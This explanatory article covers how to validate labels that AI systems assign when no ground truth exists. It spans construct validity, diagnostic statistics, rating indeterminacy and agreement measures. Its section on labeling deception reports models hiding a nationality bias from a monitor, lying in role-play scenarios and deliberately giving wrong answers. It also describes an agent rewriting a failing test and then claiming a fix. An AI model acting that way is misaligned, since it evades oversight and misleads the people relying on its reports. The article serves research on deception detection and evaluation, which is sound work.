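# Validating AI-generated labels when no ground truth exists, in science and alignment research

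## What it means to validate a label when the truth is unavailable

A label is a category or score assigned to an item, such as "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a tumor or seven out of ten for an essay. The labeler may be a person, a statistical classifier or a large language model (LLM). Validating labels means finding out how far they can be trusted. Researchers usually do this by running the labeler on items with known answers and counting its mistakes. They call those answers ground truth if they were established independently of the labeler.

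Scientists now ask models to label many things for which ground truth doesn't exist or can't be obtained. Neuroscientists sort neurons into types that their electrodes cannot detect. AI developers have language models grade other models' answers. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have language models describe parts that nobody designed. Researchers can still test such labels, but every test relies on some assumption, and the available tests depend on why the truth is missing.

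### Three recurring cases

Beau, Herzfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning strategy to identify cell types across species*, built a classifier for neurons of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain involved in controlling movement. An electrode near a neuron picks up its spikes, the brief electrical pulses that the cell fires. The classifier uses their average shape, statistics on their timing, and the layer of tissue in which the electrode sat. It returns five probabilities that add up to one, covering three cell types and the two kinds of spike fired by a fourth type, the Purkinje cell. Nobody can read the correct type off the voltage trace. With a stronger method, researchers make one type of neuron respond to light and see which cells fire when the light comes on, but this method reaches only one or two types at a time and is routine only in mice. Beau and colleagues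 recorded 3,652 neurons and ended up with 202 units whose identity they could treat as established.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades text, usually the output of another model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define it as a function that takes an item and a criterion and returns a verdict from a fixed, ordered set. In their experiments, the item is a scientific claim and the criterion is whether the claim overreaches its evidence, for example by saying that a method helps in all river basins when the evidence shows only that it may help in one. Chen and colleagues hold that the correct verdict is a fact about the claim and its evidence, whatever any annotator thinks. But there is no list of such facts, so somebody has to read the claim and the evidence and decide, and that person can be wrong.

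The case of network features comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to represent a language model's internal activity using thousands or millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a number that is nearly always zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed a language model 40 passages on which a given feature was active, each 32 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and asked for a short description. For one feature it produced "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", with a note that these often indicate a return or reversal. A million descriptions, far more than people could write by hand, cost about $200. There are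 no reference descriptions to check them against, because training produced the features and nobody specified what they were for. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), for which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, a much older model. OpenAI called the explanations imperfect. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how this process fails, points out that the models writing the descriptions are prone to unfaithful ones, and that the scores meant to catch these also come from language models.

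### Constructs and reference labels

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. A test meant to predict job performance can be checked against how well people later do the job, but a test of anxiety or latent hostility has no such outcome to check against. The committee coined the term "construct validity" for the validation of such tests. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that it applies whenever no available criterion is entirely adequate to define the quality being measured. The idea reached machine learning largely through the debate on fairness, including *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019). *Measurement and Fairness* gives the example of software that US health systems use to pick patients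 for extra care. The software is supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicts costs instead. Black and white patients with comparable needs had run up very different costs, so a model could predict costs well and still pass over Black patients who needed the care equally. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

A construct is the concept that a label is supposed to capture, here the need for care. A particular patient's need is a latent state, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and researchers must infer it from signs. Cost served as the reference label, the label that a test uses as its standard. Reference labels are easy to mistake for ground truth, particularly when experts supply them. Researchers tested *HIPPIE*, a recent neuron classifier, on three datasets of light-tagged cells, 643 neurons in all, and on a fourth dataset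 of 9,213 neurons that experts had labeled. A score on the fourth dataset measures agreement with the experts, which equals accuracy only if the experts are right.

The criterion used to validate a label may be no better than the label itself. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who wants to know whether counting dots in a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. One patient does not count dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him rigid. When asked why, the psychiatrist recalls that the man was easy and free-wheeling but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. There is no obvious reason to think that straightening a blotter is a better sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the psychiatrist's rating is just another test. Errors in the criterion can also make a worse labeler score higher. If 10% of the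 human labels are wrong, a flawless labeler scores 90% against them, while one that has learned to copy the human mistakes scores 100%.

When there is no trustworthy criterion, Cronbach and Meehl would have the researcher write down what the theory of the construct predicts, including which things should not correlate, and then check those predictions against data. In their illustration, scores on a supposed test of anxiety correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A test of academic ambition could equally produce that correlation. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation.

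They even put rough bounds on validity this way, without any ground truth. Suppose creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then 0.40 squared, or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores cannot be creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that does call for some creativity, then 36% is a floor on the share that reflects creativity, though a tentative one, because the test and the puzzle might share something irrelevant. Between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation therefore reflects creativity.

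### Reliability without validity

Reliability is how far labels stay the same when someone repeats the measurement, and validity is how far they track the construct they name. Jacobs and Wallach start from the simplest model of measurement, using a person's height:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

The *n*th reading of a person's height, ĥₙ, equals the true height h plus an error εₙ. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. On dating profiles, however, people tend to add a little to their height. If a man who is 170 cm tall adds about 3 cm every time, the heights he lists may vary by a centimeter or two, but the average of a hundred profiles will be very close to 173 cm. Repeating a measurement exposes random error but not systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same distinction to LLM judges.

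Spike width can label neurons reliably but with low validity. Neuroscientists working with monkeys have used spike shape to sort neurons of the cortex into excitatory cells, which have broader spikes, and inhibitory cells, which have narrower ones. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026), in *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations*, tested this method on 59 excitatory and 60 inhibitory macaque neurons that they had identified with light. A simple classifier based on spike shape got the type right 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A fixed rule of this kind returns the same labels every time it is run on the same recording, so rerunning it would not reveal that more than a third of them were wrong.

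Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't measure temperature. Still, 63% is better than nothing. Cronbach and Meehl and Jacobs and Wallach all argue that validity comes in degrees, so the useful question is how valid a set of labels is, and for what purpose.

### The two-by-two table

When the label is a plain yes or no, there is a standard way to lay out how it can go wrong. Suppose that an LLM judge reads 1,000 answers and flags those that it classes as containing a factual error, and suppose for the moment that the truth is known. (The numbers are invented.)

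| | Answer contains an error | Answer is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Judge passes it | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items that are truly positive, which here is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the labeler gets right, 80 / 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it gets right, 810 / 900, or 90%.

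Overall accuracy is 890 / 1,000, or 89%. A judge that passed everything would score 90%, despite having a sensitivity of zero. This is why people report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Prevalence also affects how often a flag is correct. If only 10 answers in 1,000 contain an error, the same judge catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 sound answers, so about one flag in thirteen is correct, compared with nearly one in two before. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, adds that sensitivity and specificity also vary with the sample and with how strict the test is. He notes that medical writers increasingly prefer "reference standard" to "gold standard" because so many gold standards turned out to be open to doubt.

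Without ground truth, the two middle columns disappear, and the researcher sees only that the judge flagged 170 answers and passed 830. The flagged share depends on all three quantities at once:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In this example, the judge flags 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17, or 17%, of the answers. But a perfect judge would also flag 17% if 17% of the answers contained errors, and so would a judge with a specificity of 83% reading answers with no errors at all. The flag rate gives only one equation for three unknowns: the error rate, the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. Any method for estimating accuracy without ground truth therefore needs additional information or assumptions.

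### Four reasons the truth is missing

Medicine has a large literature on testing without a perfect standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles and grouped the methods by the problem with the standard: it was too costly or invasive to use on every patient, it was sometimes wrong, or no generally accepted standard existed. A similar grouping works for labels from models, though the problems are a little different and a single project can have several of them.

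The mildest problem is cost. A specialist could check every factual statement in an AI's answer, but nobody will pay for ten thousand such checks. Properly checking a random sample still gives unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and a way to correct the overall count. The sample needs to be larger than people expect. A random 100 of the answers in the table would include about ten with errors, and if the judge caught eight of those, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 49% to 94%. If the specialist reads only the flagged answers, she never sees the 20 errors the judge missed, and the sensitivity calculated from her checks is 100%. This is called verification bias, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 48 statistical methods for correcting it.

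Sometimes the truth is available only for other items. A lab may have light-tagged neurons from mice and want to label neurons from monkeys. It can measure the labeler's accuracy very well on the mice, but the result applies to the monkeys only as far as the two sets are alike, and they may not be. Beau and colleagues trained a classifier on spike shapes recorded in vitro, with the electrode in direct contact with the cell, and it could not classify neurons recorded in living animals. A researcher in this position can compare the inputs from the two sets, test the labeler on items that differ from the familiar ones in known ways, and build items with a planted answer, such as a good essay with one error inserted. But planted errors may also differ from natural ones, for example by being easier to spot.

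Competent people also disagree about some items. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) calls a task indeterminate when it has no single correct rating, and notes that even one expert may find several ratings reasonable. Evaluators usually take a majority vote and call the result a gold label. If six experts in ten would accept a piece of code, a judge that rejects it is marked wrong even though the other four would reject it too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forcing raters to choose one option with letting them tick every option they find reasonable, including both yes and no. People are not always consistent with themselves either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave human evaluators consistency tests designed for LLM judges and found that their judgments were not reliably consistent on complex tasks.

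When people disagree about a label, researchers can still measure how much they disagree, and compare the model with the whole spread of human answers instead of the majority answer. They can also try to estimate each labeler's accuracy from the pattern of disagreements, but this assumes that every item has a right answer, and for some items that is in doubt.

Labels are hardest to validate when the concept is too loosely defined for there to be a right answer. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists who both study aggressiveness. One means open assault, and the other includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. People who label AI transcripts for deception or describe a model's features face the same difficulty. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words to do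 with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no comparably simple description. Asking what the feature "means" could refer to either its effects or what activates it. "Reputation" is the right label for its effects, but doubtful at best as a label for what activates it.

In that situation, sensitivity and specificity are undefined rather than just unknown, because nobody could sort the items into true positives and true negatives even with unlimited time and money. A researcher can still repeat the labeling, see whether the labels predict anything else of interest, and try null cases, which are inputs built so that a valid test should find nothing in them. Labels that fail such checks are suspect under almost any definition of the concept, but passing does not show that labels are correct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science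 Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine learning researchers appear to go from a loose background concept to a measuring instrument with little work in between to define the concept. Someone has to write that definition before collecting more labels can help.

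## Defining a label so that it can be right or wrong

Suppose a company asks people to mark online comments as "toxic" or "not toxic", and one comment reads "Nice work, genius." It is a joke between friends and probably an insult from a stranger responding to a failed experiment, but the raters see only the comment. Even a rater who knew that a stranger wrote it might not be sure whether mild sarcasm counts as toxic. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which lack context, from vague tasks, which rest on a poorly defined concept. Showing raters the whole conversation would fix the ambiguity and defining "toxic" better would fix the vagueness, but hiring more raters would not fix either problem.

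Some definitions give every item one correct label. If "toxic" means "contains a word from this list", careful raters will all agree, and a model that answers differently is wrong. But the list would miss a sarcastic "Nice work, genius", and it would flag people who quote an insult to complain about it. A looser definition comes closer to what people mean by toxicity, but leaves some comments with two acceptable labels. Other items have no correct label under the definition as written. For example, a rater asked whether a sentence in a novel is factually accurate has no right answer unless the instructions cover fiction. It helps to count such items in a dataset before measuring anyone's accuracy on it.

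### Response sets and forced choices

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan and colleagues) uses "rating indeterminacy" to mean that a rater could reasonably give an item more than one label. This differs from ordinary disagreement, where two raters are each certain of opposite labels. But most rating tasks use forced choice, meaning that each rater must pick exactly one label, so two raters who both find an item borderline may also pick opposite labels, and the data look the same. If raters may instead mark every label they find reasonable, the paper calls the marked labels a response set.

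Suppose ten raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Four accept only "safe", and six accept either "safe" or "unsafe". If those six all choose "unsafe" when they must pick one label, perhaps out of caution, the majority label is "unsafe" by six votes to four. An LLM judge that answered "safe" would then be marked wrong, even though all ten raters accept that label.

The step from response sets to forced choices depends on how people break ties. If f is the probability that a rater who accepts both labels picks "unsafe" when forced, then

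share choosing "unsafe" = share accepting only "unsafe" + f × share accepting both

In the example, f is 1 and the share is 0 + 1 × 0.6, or 60%. If the six had tossed coins, f would be 0.5, about 30% would have chosen "unsafe", and the majority label would most likely have been "safe". The raters' opinions of the answer are the same in both cases. For tasks with more labels, Guerdan and colleagues collect these probabilities in a table they call the forced-choice translation matrix.

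Forced choices alone aren't enough to work out which answers each rater would accept. A 60% vote for "unsafe" could come from six raters who accept only "unsafe" and four who accept only "safe", or from ten raters who accept both, six of whom happened to pick "unsafe". Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices determine the response sets (the answers each rater accepts) only if the task is "fully specified", meaning it has a separate option for every response set a rater might have. A yes/no task becomes fully specified if the evaluator adds "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion would fit the votes, no matter how many the evaluator collects.

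With response sets, someone still has to decide how to treat a borderline item. In the example, "safe" has 100% support and "unsafe" has 60%. A moderator who removes everything that most raters could reasonably call unsafe would take the answer down, while one who removes only what most raters could not accept as safe would leave it up. Guerdan and colleagues let whoever uses the labels decide by setting a threshold, the minimum share of raters who must include the positive label in their response sets for an item to count as positive. The decision seems to belong with the user of the labels, because under forced choice the raters make it without telling anyone, and each may make it differently.

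Language models also have to pick one label when they consider both acceptable, and this can make a good judge look bad. Suppose people accept both "safe" and "unsafe" for a hundred borderline answers, but choose "safe" when forced to pick one. One judge also accepts both labels for all hundred but chooses "unsafe" when forced, while a second judge accepts only "safe". Under forced choice, the first judge never agrees with people and the second always does. But if a moderator wants to catch anything that could reasonably count as unsafe, the first judge correctly identifies all hundred answers and the second misses them all.

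Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in eleven existing rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with nine commercial language models as candidate judges. They asked the models for both kinds of rating, ten times per item. They then compared the judge that each measure of agreement ranked first with the judge that was best at either making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block or estimating what share of outputs had some property. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, standard validation chose judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an example that Guerdan and colleagues released with their code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

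The human half of this experiment is partly simulated. The datasets held only forced choices from people, so nobody knows which response sets those people would have given. Guerdan and colleagues filled the gap with an assumed number, β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. If p is the share of raters who chose the positive label, then

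support for the positive label = p + β × (1 − p)

If 20% of raters call a comment toxic and β is 0.3, then 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.44, so 44% would accept "toxic". With a threshold of 40%, the comment counts as toxic, but it would not if β were zero. For people, the researchers tried a range of β values taken from their measurements of the models. Those measurements varied widely between models, and in the preprint, β for judging the fluency of summaries ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

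There is direct evidence that models break ties differently from one another, but how much damage this does depends on how people break them. The 31% is a worst case. In the preprint, the best forced-choice measure chose judges nearly as good as those chosen with response sets until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The simulation also used the same β for every item in a task, which is unrealistic for most raters, since someone who calls a plain "thank you" harmless is unlikely to accept "toxic" as well.

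Despite these doubts, the practical advice is worth following because it takes little effort. Evaluators should add a well-defined "maybe" or "tie" option where they can, and collect response sets where they can't. If they already have a large set of forced choices, they can collect both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items and use those to estimate the conversion. In the preprint, this worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If they have only forced choices, they should compare the judge with the full distribution of human answers. Raters may even find ticking several boxes easier than deciding between yes and no, though probably not when there are many options.

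Response sets also have limits. Raters may disagree about what counts as "reasonable", so that word needs a definition as much as "toxic" does. The method works only for tasks with a fixed list of options, not for scores on a continuous scale. For a yes/no question, a rater can answer "yes", "no" or both, but can't indicate that neither label fits.

### Why deception is hard to label

In the examples so far, a rater could see everything relevant to the label, or could have if given the context. Deception is different because the label depends partly on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a shortage of trustworthy labels is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception. They want a detector that raises an alarm when an AI system is deceiving its users or developers, and testing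 one requires transcripts that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

Smith and colleagues worry most about strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. A false statement isn't enough, since the model may simply be mistaken, and neither is a statement that reliably misleads people. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner now thinks it needs the toilet. Smith and colleagues want the label "strategic deception" only for cases like a poker bluff, where the player bets high because of what the bet will make the opponent believe.

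To tell whether a dog is bluffing or acting out of habit, a researcher has to look at how it would behave in other circumstances. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly isn't fooled, it is probably acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from disfavored groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The model might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might only have learned a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess it was habit because the training was so narrow, but the summaries look the same either way.

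Role-play causes a different problem. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering eyes. Under MASK's rules this would be a lie, because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, any more than a novelist is. They asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use, and the larger models generally judged most of MASK's prompts implausible. Because a yes-or-no question like that may itself draw attention to the artificiality, they also asked Gemini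 2.5 Pro what job the author of such a prompt probably had. It very often guessed an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users.

They raise the same doubt about a widely used test in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, trades on an insider tip and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade. If the model takes the scenario as a game set up by the user, it has deceived a fictional boss but not the user.

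An apparent lie may sometimes be an attempt to follow awkward instructions. In an early version of a dataset called Harm Pressure, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, explains that a correct answer will help to make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A model that knows the answer and gives a wrong one appears to be lying for a good cause. But Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, frequently gave the wrong letter and then said it had done so on purpose to disrupt the user's plan, which is odd if it meant to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues think the demand for a letter probably conflicted with the model's tendency to refuse, though they allow that it may have been trying to deceive and doing it badly. The dataset's creators have since toned the prompt down.

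A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues wrote instructions telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When they later told it, "You can stop roleplaying now", and asked about its identity, Gemini usually still claimed to be Qwen. The same request almost always got Gemini to give its real identity after the MASK scenarios, and it also worked when the instructions had said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed its belief about itself, which would make its answers false but honest.

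That evidence is only suggestive. A model that was just following instructions might treat "pretend" as permission to stop pretending later, but not "you are". But instruction-following alone would not explain why Gemini dropped the identities of obviously fictional characters and of politicians more easily than the identity of Qwen, so the plausibility of the identity seems to have mattered.

A model's "beliefs" need a definition too. Smith and colleagues take theirs from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict its behavior. Knowing two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions helps people guess the third. For example, a hungry dog that walks past a full bowl probably hasn't noticed it. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and its only actions in a conversation are statements,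 whose sincerity is in question. There may also be no fact about whether a system holds a particular belief. If someone says that they left their keycard at home, there may be no answer to whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

Looking inside the network may not settle whether a model is being deceptive. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) warn that a belief or intention need not correspond to any single thing inside the network. For example, a chess program can "know" that one move is better than another as a result of its whole search, without any one part of the algorithm containing that knowledge. Some states of language models may be simpler. Researchers have found an internal direction that reliably makes models refuse requests. But nobody has shown that deception works in the same way, and showing it would require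 examples of deception that were already correctly labeled.

### Narrower definitions

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. The most promising is to drop intention from the definition and label a statement as a lie whenever the model believes it to be false. This definition would still cover all strategic deception that relies on false statements, but not misleading someone with true statements.

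Smith and colleagues think that this leaves much of the difficulty, since the labeler still has to know what the model believes and how to treat fiction. In an online reply to their paper, a researcher who works on lie detection agreed that progress had been slow for the reasons they gave, but argued that for many factual statements there is a clear, measurable answer to whether a model believes them. The researcher's own group had got this definition wrong in a paper and corrected it after criticism from the DeepMind team.

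A lie label can probably be defined so that it is right or wrong for plain matters of fact. A workable rule might be to ask the model about a statement in twenty neutral conversations with different wording. A later contradiction would count as a lie only if the model had answered the same way nearly every time and the later prompt did not invite fiction. If the neutral answers varied, the label would be "undetermined". Someone else could then show that a labeler was wrong about a particular transcript. The rule would not cover every kind of lie. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a contest for lie detectors, notes that the contest's lies were mostly factual claims that a judge could check without understanding goals or intent, and that a model can also lie in how it weighs evidence.

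Even simple rules can produce unreliable labels. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and counted contradictions as possible lies. When they had GPT-5 review the cases with fuller information, about 25% of the labels changed. One reason was that a model's answers vary at random. A rule that counts every switch toward the user's opinion as flattery will include some switches that happened by chance, just as the model sometimes switches away from the user's opinion by chance. The definition they gave GPT-5 was inconsistent. It said not to infer intent, but it also excluded honest mistakes and described one kind of lie as "deliberately" leaving out information.

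The label also depends on which statement is checked. In another MASK scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model being tested said yes but invented reassuring details, such as that a professional pest control service was already working on the problem. MASK checks each transcript against one key statement, here that the staff know about the rodents, so it labeled the answer honest. A language model that read the whole transcript labeled the answer deceptive, and Smith and colleagues agree with the language model in this case.

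Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some state in it that they intend to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such statements as good evidence of deception. Transcripts without them can't safely be labeled honest, however, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. If researchers labeled transcripts only by whether they contained such a statement, every case of unstated deception would count as honest, and a detector could score well merely by spotting words that state an intent to deceive. More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning.

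Researchers can instead train a model to hold a particular belief and deny it, but they still have to check that the training produced the belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of models that others had trained to misbehave. For most of the families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

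Models that take actions as well as produce text may offer better evidence of deception, because their actions can contradict their words. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a failing test so that it passes, then report that it has fixed the bug. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such cases, although behavior in real tasks also has more innocent explanations to rule out. They are less optimistic that a detector built on simple lies will work on strategic ones. It might, but confirming that would require labeled examples of strategic deception.

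Another commenter on their paper questioned the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver. A human actor has a real self to return to, but a language model can produce many characters, and it is unclear whether its usual helpful persona is any more "real" than the others. The commenter argued that safety depends on whether the model would drop the role if the stakes became high. This question is clearer but hard to test, because researchers would have to stage an emergency that the model would not treat as more fiction.

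It may be possible to test a lie detector without labeling which statements are lies. Smith and colleagues suggest using games in which players do better if they lie well. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if one of them gets the detector and starts winning more often, the detector is giving useful information. The game must not let the detector help in other ways. In Werewolf, where a few players are werewolves and have to hide it, a detector could help a player win by working out who the werewolves are, without being able to tell when someone is lying.

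## Measuring agreement between a model and human labelers

Once a label is defined, the usual way to test a model's labels is to have people label some of the same items and see how often they agree with the model. This works even for concepts that no instrument can measure. But the human labels are only a reference and may be wrong. The result also depends a great deal on the formula used to calculate agreement.

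### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose that an LLM judge and a human both read 1,000 transcripts and flag those in which a model deceives its user. (The numbers in this and the next few examples are invented.)

| | Human flags it | Human passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Judge passes it | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items that the judge and the human label the same way, here (20 + 920) / 1,000, or 94%. Agreement is this high even though the judge misses 30 of the 50 transcripts that the human flagged, or 60%. As with accuracy, a judge that never flagged anything would score higher, at 95%.

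Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeler kept the same flag rate but chose which transcripts to flag at random. Each labeler flags 5% of the transcripts. By chance, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the judge that never flags anything gets 0.

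Suppose instead that the classes are evenly split. Both labelers flag 470 transcripts, neither flags another 470, and each flags 30 that the other does not. Agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.88. Kappa distinguishes this judge, which misses only 6% of what the human flagged, from the previous one, even though their percent agreement is the same.

Kappa can mislead when people compare it across datasets. A judge that flags 90% of what a human flags and passes 95% of what the human passes has a kappa of 0.85 if the human flags half of the items. If the human flags 2% of them, the same judge has a kappa of 0.40. A low kappa may therefore be due to a bad judge or a rare class.

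Kappa can also be higher for a judge whose flag rate is further from the human's. Suppose a human flags 60 items out of 100. One judge flags 70, another flags 30, and each agrees with the human on 60 items. The first judge's kappa is 0.13 and the second's is 0.26, because the second judge would agree with the human less often by chance. Kappa also treats the two labelers alike, so it doesn't show whether a judge misses deception or flags it too often. It is best to publish the four counts along with any summary.

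For ordered scores, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The usual version penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Weighted kappa can hide a consistent bias. If a human gives the scores 1 to 4 equally often and the model always scores one point higher, the two never agree, but their weighted kappa is 0.71.

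### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares two labelers who have labeled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of labelers, and it allows for gaps where some people skipped some items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between two labels that different people gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. For plain categories, the difference is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared distance. In the first example, Dₒ is 0.06 and Dₑ is about 0.095, so alpha is 0.37, the same as kappa.

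Alpha suits crowdsourced data, where each item may have a different set of labelers. Like kappa, it is sensitive to rare classes. It also measures agreement across the whole group, so it is a poor test of any one labeler. Suppose nine people always agree with one another and flag half of the items, while the tenth labeler, a judge, flips a coin. Only 9 of the 45 pairs include the judge, and those pairs disagree half the time, so Dₒ is 0.1 and Dₑ is 0.5. Alpha for the ten is 0.80, even though the judge's labels carry no information about the items.

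The intraclass correlation is for scores on a continuous scale, such as essay marks. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + labeler variance + error variance)

Labeler variance arises when some labelers score higher than others on average. The "consistency" version of the ICC leaves that term out and measures only whether the difference between labelers' scores stays the same from item to item. If a human's essay marks have a standard deviation of two points and the judge always marks two points higher, the consistency version gives 1 and the absolute-agreement version above gives 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking essays but not for deciding which ones pass.

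The ICC also depends on how varied the items are. If the labelers have no bias and an error variance of 1, the ICC is 0.80 for essays whose true marks have a variance of 4 but 0.20 when that variance is 0.25, even though the labelers are equally precise in both cases. Some studies report the ICC for the average of several labelers, which is of little use for judging a model that labels alone. If one labeler's ICC is 0.50, the average of five has an ICC of 0.83.

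### Human agreement as a yardstick

No single kappa threshold suits every task. A kappa of 0.6 might be poor for spotting spelling mistakes and excellent for spotting irony, so researchers often compare the model's agreement with human labelers to the labelers' agreement with one another.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) applies this standard to a benchmark in which models look for formulas that describe scientific data. LLM judges make three kinds of decision: whether a formula behaves as a scientific law should (validity), how much of a hidden formula it recovers (structure), and whether a formula that a model wrote without seeing any data matches the published one (memorization). Five researchers with scientific training relabeled 135 items for each kind of decision, 15 from each of nine models, without seeing the judge's label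 or the model's name. Their majority vote was used as the human label.

| Decision | Exact agreement, judge and experts | Kappa, judge and expert majority | Kappa, pairs of experts (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62 to 0.88) |
| Validity | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91) |
| Structure | 67% | 0.84 (weighted) | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.90) |

The structure score has five levels, and the two ratings were within one level of each other in all but two of the 135 comparisons. This is why its weighted kappa is high even though only 67% of the ratings matched exactly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable enough to use, because each judge's kappa falls within the range for pairs of experts. For validity, the judge's kappa of 0.82 is the lowest value in that range.

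The comparison also favors the judge, because a majority vote of five people contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels and is therefore easier to agree with. If every expert is right 90% of the time on a balanced yes/no task and makes mistakes independently, two experts would have a kappa of 0.64 with each other. A judge could reach 0.64 against the majority while being wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 10% for each expert. Comparing the judge with one expert at a time is fairer. Huang and colleagues also report those figures, which range from 0.66 to 0.88, still close to the human range.

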